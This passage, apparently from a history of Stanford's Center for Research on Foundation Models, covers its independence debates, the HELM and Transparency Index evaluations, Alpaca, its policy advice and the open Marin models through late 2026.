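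These conditions narrowed the term's meaning considerably. Bommasani and colleagues had given BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP as examples, but only GPT-3 met the order's size requirement. When the agency consulted the public on such models in 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, still used the wider sense. CDT (2024) listed BERT among the open foundation models whose benefits it wanted the government to protect. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

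Elsewhere, lawmakers and officials switched to other terms. Britain renamed its group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023 and soon afterward turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The final EU act regulates "general-purpose AI models", and the EU's AI Office used the same term when it began drafting codes of practice, according to Partnership on AI. Even so, a Stanford HAI brief on the newly negotiated act described its exemptions as applying to "open foundation models". California's 2025 law is called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Rob Reich, who had helped shape the center's thinking, later co-wrote advice to the state on implementing it, according to Stanford HAI.

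The center's idea has lasted better than the term it chose. The final EU definition still mentions self-supervision at scale, and California defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than a set amount of computing. The changes in terminology seem to have been mostly about scope. "Frontier" refers to the most powerful systems, which worried governments most in 2023, and "general-purpose" describes what a model can do without implying that it is a foundation for anything else. "General-purpose" therefore avoids Malik's complaint, but there is little sign that lawmakers had it in mind.

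### Independence from industry

Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, an online collective that builds open models, shared Mitchell's concern about company computing. She told Tech Brew that industry control of research had once led doctors to endorse cigarettes and energy companies to suppress findings on climate change.

The best version of the challenge came from Potts, a friend of the center. In June 2022 he told Liang that he liked to think of himself as independent, but that his students often got jobs at the big technology companies and Stanford researchers often got funding from them. He worried that this affected what he was willing to say, and asked whether Liang had the same worry about the center.

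Liang called it a tough question that was on his mind. He drew an analogy to computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker first, because publishing it at once would let others exploit it. He said the center would likewise tell a company about a problem with its model and give it a chance to make repairs. If the company did nothing, the center would have a right to challenge the company publicly.

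The analogy works for some problems, such as a way of getting a model to reveal private data. It works less well for bias or unreliability, where secrecy protects the company's reputation more than the public, and the people affected would benefit from knowing early. Security researchers also commonly set a deadline, after which they publish the flaw even if the maker hasn't fixed it. Liang mentioned no deadline, and he spoke of a right to go public, though a stricter policy would have required it.

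Potts then proposed a test case in which a company lets the center examine a model it has invested heavily in, the center finds the model unsafe beyond repair, and the company will not withdraw it. Liang said it would be interesting when that came up. He pointed out that companies know far more than outsiders about the harm their products do, which was why he wanted them to disclose more. He also said that the center had no staff to carry out audits.

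The center continued to present its independence as an advantage. Stanford CRFM's *Year in Review 2022* (2023) says that as a non-commercial body it was in a unique position to describe and shape the models' effects on society. The review also describes BioMedLM, a biomedical model with 2.7 billion parameters that the center built with MosaicML, a company that sold tools for training models. They released the model openly, so others also benefited, but the collaboration still gives outsiders a reason to ask how freely the center could criticize MosaicML.

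By April 2026, Liang's conference biography described him as a co-founder of two companies, Together AI and Simile AI. Simile builds simulations of human behavior. Together, which Liang and Chris Ré helped to found in 2022, rents out computing power and sells access to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It is also one of the companies that have given the center computing power, so the center's director has an interest in one of its suppliers. Together benefits when governments don't restrict open models. In March 2024 the institute advised the US government to consider only the risk that open models add to what closed models and search engines already make possible, and stressed open models' unique benefits (Stanford HAI, 2024).

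It would be unfair to attribute the advice to Liang's role in Together. The center had promised open tools at its launch and argued for releasing models in its founding report, both before the company existed. Liang is at least as likely to have helped start Together because he already believed in open models. The ties also don't show that anyone altered a finding, and the center has since given low transparency scores to companies that support it. But a low score harms a company much less than withdrawing a product would, and no case as hard as the one Potts described appears to have become public. The influence he feared would also be difficult to detect from outside, since it would mostly affect which questions researchers decided not to ask.

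## What the center did after its launch (2021 to 2026)

The center began by working on tools for training language models. In 2022 it turned to measuring models that other organizations had built, and in 2024 it started training its own models again, on a much larger scale.

### The first year

The center's first tool was Mistral, the toolkit for training models like GPT-2 that Karamcheti and Orr presented at the August 2021 workshop. It is unrelated to the later French company Mistral AI. Karamcheti and Orr's team used the toolkit to train five models with 124 million parameters and five with 355 million. Models of the same size differed only in the random numbers used in training. The team published more than 600 copies of each model, saved at different points in training, so other researchers could watch an ability or a bias develop and check whether it was due to chance.

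They also published their fix for the unstable runs at 355 million parameters. The problem was in attention, the calculation of how much each word matters to the others. Some of the numbers grew too large for the low-precision format used to speed up training, and doing that step at higher precision helped. Mistral was the kind of open tool HAI had promised at the launch, although GPT-2 was already two years old.

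The founding report had proposed a neutral board to choose outside testers for unreleased models. Liang, Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and Rob Reich developed the idea in their May 2022 call for community norms. A developer would announce which models it could open to researchers, and researchers would apply, explaining what access they needed and why. The board would review the applications, but the developer would make the final decision.

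Liang explained the reasoning in his interview with Potts a month later. Google and DeepMind gave outsiders little access, OpenAI was somewhere in the middle, and Meta had just released a model openly. He thought the main problem was less any one company's choice than that each company decided alone on a matter that affected everyone. OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs had just published a joint statement on deploying language models, which Liang considered well-intentioned but short on detail. He wanted companies to commit to safety targets by a set date, as countries do with carbon emissions. No developer appears to have set up the board.

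In the same interview, Liang grouped the center's work into three pillars. Social responsibility meant documenting and evaluating models and building norms. Technical advances included new designs, training methods, and the infrastructure researchers needed to test them. Applications meant working with other departments on their data. The center doesn't seem to have reached his target of about 20 billion parameters until 2025. In the meantime, its best-known work was on social responsibility.

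### HELM

Liang told Potts that people buying access to a foundation model needed something like a nutrition label. The center published its attempt at one, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), in November 2022.

Researchers at the time usually reported a model's accuracy on a task. If they tested for bias, they often used a separate set of examples that had little to do with the task. HELM combines scenarios, such as answering questions about a story, with seven kinds of measurement: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. For question answering, HELM counts the correct answers, then repeats the questions with typing errors to test robustness and rewrites some of them in African American English to test fairness. To test calibration, it compares the model's confidence with how often it is right.

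"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) tested 30 models from 12 organizations on 42 scenarios. Before HELM, the average model had published results on 18 percent of the 16 core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. HELM raised the figure to 96 percent. The commercial models cost about $38,000 to query, and the open ones took about 19,500 hours of processor time. A university could afford this, which helps explain why the center did well at evaluation while its plans to train models moved slowly.

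The extra measurements sometimes revealed large weaknesses that accuracy alone did not show. On questions about stories, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia had the third-best accuracy, at 73 percent. With small changes to the text, such as typing errors, its score fell to 39 percent.

HELM could cover only models that its team could access, so Google's PaLM was missing. Liang had told Potts that he wanted to move away from leaderboards and that there would be no certificate for doing well. But HELM's website ranks models by how often each beats the others, and people can easily read that as a leaderboard. Liang also wanted to record what the tests left out, and HELM does list gaps in its own coverage. Somebody building a service for elderly people, for example, can see that they need to collect new data.

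Liang had also wanted to measure people and models working together. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, which appeared separately in December 2022, had participants use four models for tasks such as solving crosswords and writing metaphors. The model that did best on its own was not always the most helpful to the participants.

HELM later grew into a family of tests. For MedHELM, released in 2025, 29 clinicians helped draw up a list of 121 medical tasks, including writing notes and answering patients' messages. MedHELM is one of the clearer examples of the center using expertise from elsewhere on campus, as its founders intended.

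### The Transparency Index

HELM shows how a model behaves, but it can't show what data the developer used, who labeled it, or how many people rely on the model. In October 2023, the center and researchers from MIT and Princeton published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much of this information developers disclose. Stanford HAI later announced an advisory board for the index, whose members included the political philosopher Danielle Allen.

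The first index consisted of 100 yes-or-no questions about each developer's leading model. Of these, 32 were about what went into the model (including data, labor and computing), 33 were about the model itself, and 35 were about its distribution and use. Two researchers scored each answer from public information, and the developer could then dispute the result.

Ten developers averaged 37 points. Meta came first with 54 for Llama 2, and Amazon came last with 12. Of the 100 criteria, 82 were each met by at least one developer, which makes it hard for the others to argue that this kind of disclosure is impractical.

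The scores are less useful for comparing developers. BigScience, a volunteer research project, scored one point lower than Meta, even though it had documented its training data far more openly. Every question has the same weight, so a developer can gain as much by giving users a way to send feedback as by naming its data sources. Researchers at EleutherAI objected that the index confused transparency with other kinds of good corporate behavior.

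In May 2024 the transparency index's average score rose to 58, across 14 developers. The team had begun asking companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed information they had not previously made public. In December 2025 the average fell to 40, only three points above where it had started two years earlier. Stanford HAI published the team's summary under the headline "Transparency in AI is on the Decline". IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Some of the fall may be due to new questions and newly included companies, so the 2024 and 2025 averages are not strictly comparable.

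### Smaller models and tools

While the center was measuring other organizations' models, its members also built some smaller models and tools:

- **BioMedLM** (December 2022), the biomedical model built with MosaicML, learned from medical abstracts and papers. It cost about $38,000 to train and scored 50 percent on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, a very good result for its size. Within weeks, Google reported 68 percent with a model 200 times as large. BioMedLM served the center's aim of applying the technology in other fields, and showed how quickly a larger general model could overtake a specialized one.
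- **Alpaca** (March 2023) was a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that followed instructions. The team started with 175 tasks written by people and had an OpenAI model generate 52,000 more examples for under $500. Fine-tuning cost less than $100.
- **Ecosystem Graphs** (March 2023) mapped which datasets, models and products depended on which others. The first version covered 262 of them, from 63 organizations. It put into practice the founding report's wish that people could trace a harm back to a shared model.
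- **Levanter** (June 2023), a new training toolkit led by the engineer David Hall, replaced Mistral. A researcher could stop a run, restart it, and get exactly the same result, which makes it much easier to find the cause of a failure. It later became the basis for the center's larger models.

Alpaca attracted the most attention. In the team's own small blind comparison, people preferred its answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. The team took down the public demonstration about a week after release because of its cost and because their filters did not reliably stop false or harmful answers, but they left the data and code online. Other groups quickly copied the method, so in this respect the center did a lot to make research cheaper.

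But the near tie was misleading. Later in 2023, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, by researchers mostly at Berkeley, found that models trained this way picked up a stronger model's confident style without much of its factual knowledge. Alpaca was also built on Meta's model and trained on examples from OpenAI's, so academics still depended on the companies.

### Advice to governments

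Stanford CRFM's *About Us* lists AI policy as a fourth area of work, alongside three that roughly match Liang's pillars. Bommasani handled much of the policy work. Stanford RegLab's page *Rishi Bommasani* describes him as the center's Society Lead during his doctorate.

When the US government asked for comments on open models in 2024, about two dozen people signed a group response that Stanford CRFM lists among its policy papers. The signatories ranged from Jaan Tallinn, who funds work on the risk of human extinction from AI, to Nathan Lambert, who builds open models.

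California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked Fei-Fei Li and two other academics to lead a group of advisers. Their California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, recommended more disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protections, and a system for reporting incidents. Bommasani, its lead author, credits the report with leading to the first American laws on frontier AI.

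There is good evidence for some of that influence. The law California passed that September requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require outside testing, though. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had also written the vetoed bill and would probably have tried again without the report.

Bommasani was also one of the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its transparency chapter includes a standard form for describing a model's data, computing and energy use. The Transparency Index had covered much of this information for two years.

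The same month, he and colleagues published "Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy" in *Science*. They argued that governments should base AI rules on evidence and help produce that evidence rather than simply wait for it. Laws can do this, for example, by requiring companies to disclose their safety practices or by protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith. Such laws would help address a problem Liang had described in 2022, that companies know much more than anyone else about the harm their products do.

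These roles belonged to individuals, so it is hard to say how much credit the center deserves. At the least, it had given Bommasani several years to work on the questions governments were now asking.

### Marin

Hall and Liang started Marin in 2024 and announced it in May 2025. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) explains that the center ran it as an "open lab". Companies such as Meta already released open-weight models, but Marin also made its development process public. Its researchers propose each experiment on GitHub, where anyone can comment on the code and follow the results, including the failures.

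The Marin team first aimed to match Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a fully open model, using computing donated by Google. Marin 8B equaled or beat Llama on 16 of 19 tests, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026). The team wrote in its retrospective that it did not plan the phases of training in advance. It changed course as deadlines moved and new data appeared, and wrote down what it had done.

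The next model had 32 billion parameters, more than the size Liang had talked about in 2022. According to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), one person kept the run going on most days in the summer of 2025. The Marin team describes a long period of instability after about 70,000 steps, which they fixed by changing the model partway through. The main change was again to attention, where they rescaled the numbers going into the calculation to keep them from growing out of control. Stanford's GPT-2 team had lost months to a similar problem, partly because other developers had not published their fixes, but the record of the Marin run is public.

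Hall concluded that the project could not go any further with one full-time employee and borrowed computers. In mid-2025 Marin joined Open Athena, a nonprofit founded the year before to give academics access to the most advanced AI. Its founders include David Siegel, a co-founder of the hedge fund Two Sigma. Within about a year, Marin's full-time staff grew from one to ten.

In August 2026 the team began training a model with 535 billion parameters. The foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori donated the computing, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The model is a mixture of experts, meaning it sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of its many specialized parts. About 23 billion parameters are active at a time.

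Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for every token. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, therefore took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The new Marin model, with 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴. The project that grew out of Liang's idea of training a GPT-3 at Stanford has now used about eight times GPT-3's computation. Leading companies have also increased the computation they use. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about eight times as many as the Marin model.

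Before the run, the team published a forecast of the model's score on a standard test, based on runs 300 times smaller. They also chose a cautious design. Dial (2026) explains in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that they had 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and a December deadline, so avoiding a failed run mattered more than trying the newest ideas. In the weeks before the run began, they used the hardware as much as possible to expose hidden faults. One was a calculation error that appeared in about one run in ten, and only about once every 10,000 steps in those runs.

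The caution helped, and pretraining finished on November 5, ahead of the planned date of December 1. As of early December, the team does not appear to have released the finished model or its test results, so it is too early to judge its quality.

The best indication so far comes from Snowball, a smaller mixture-of-experts model that Marin released in October. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) estimates that it is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Feuer found that one difficulty was post-training, for which there is very little good public data. Other new AI companies buy such data privately, but an open project can't do that and still publish everything, so more chips would not solve the problem.

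### The center in late 2026

Marin is now only partly the center's project. Liang still leads the center and speaks publicly about Marin, but Open Athena employs all the engineers who work on Marin full-time. The 535-billion-parameter run shows that a small team can train a large model in the open, but it is weaker evidence that a university can, because the staff and the computing both came from outside Stanford.

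In May 2026 HAI merged with Stanford Data Science, according to Stanford University's *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute* (2026). The combined institute kept HAI's name, and the computer scientist James Landay became its director. Its leaders said they wanted larger research teams and were betting on academic openness, according to Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI’s Next Era* (2026). In late November Stanford HAI's *Centers & Labs* still listed the center, led by Liang, alongside several data science centers.

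Stanford HAI, the institute that houses the center, has also taken up the center's two specialties, openness and evaluation. In January 2026 it announced an agreement with the Swiss National AI Institute to explore jointly building open models and ways to test them (Stanford HAI, 2026). The announcement does not mention the center.

On November 10, Bommasani also launched a nonprofit with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) explains that they expect AI to transform society, but at a pace limited by how quickly people and institutions can change. They plan to measure AI's benefits and harms, test whether AI systems can do open-ended research, and look for ways to make institutions more resilient. Much of this continues the social side of the center's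 work. Bommasani's personal website still describes him as a senior research scholar at HAI, so he may be doing both jobs.
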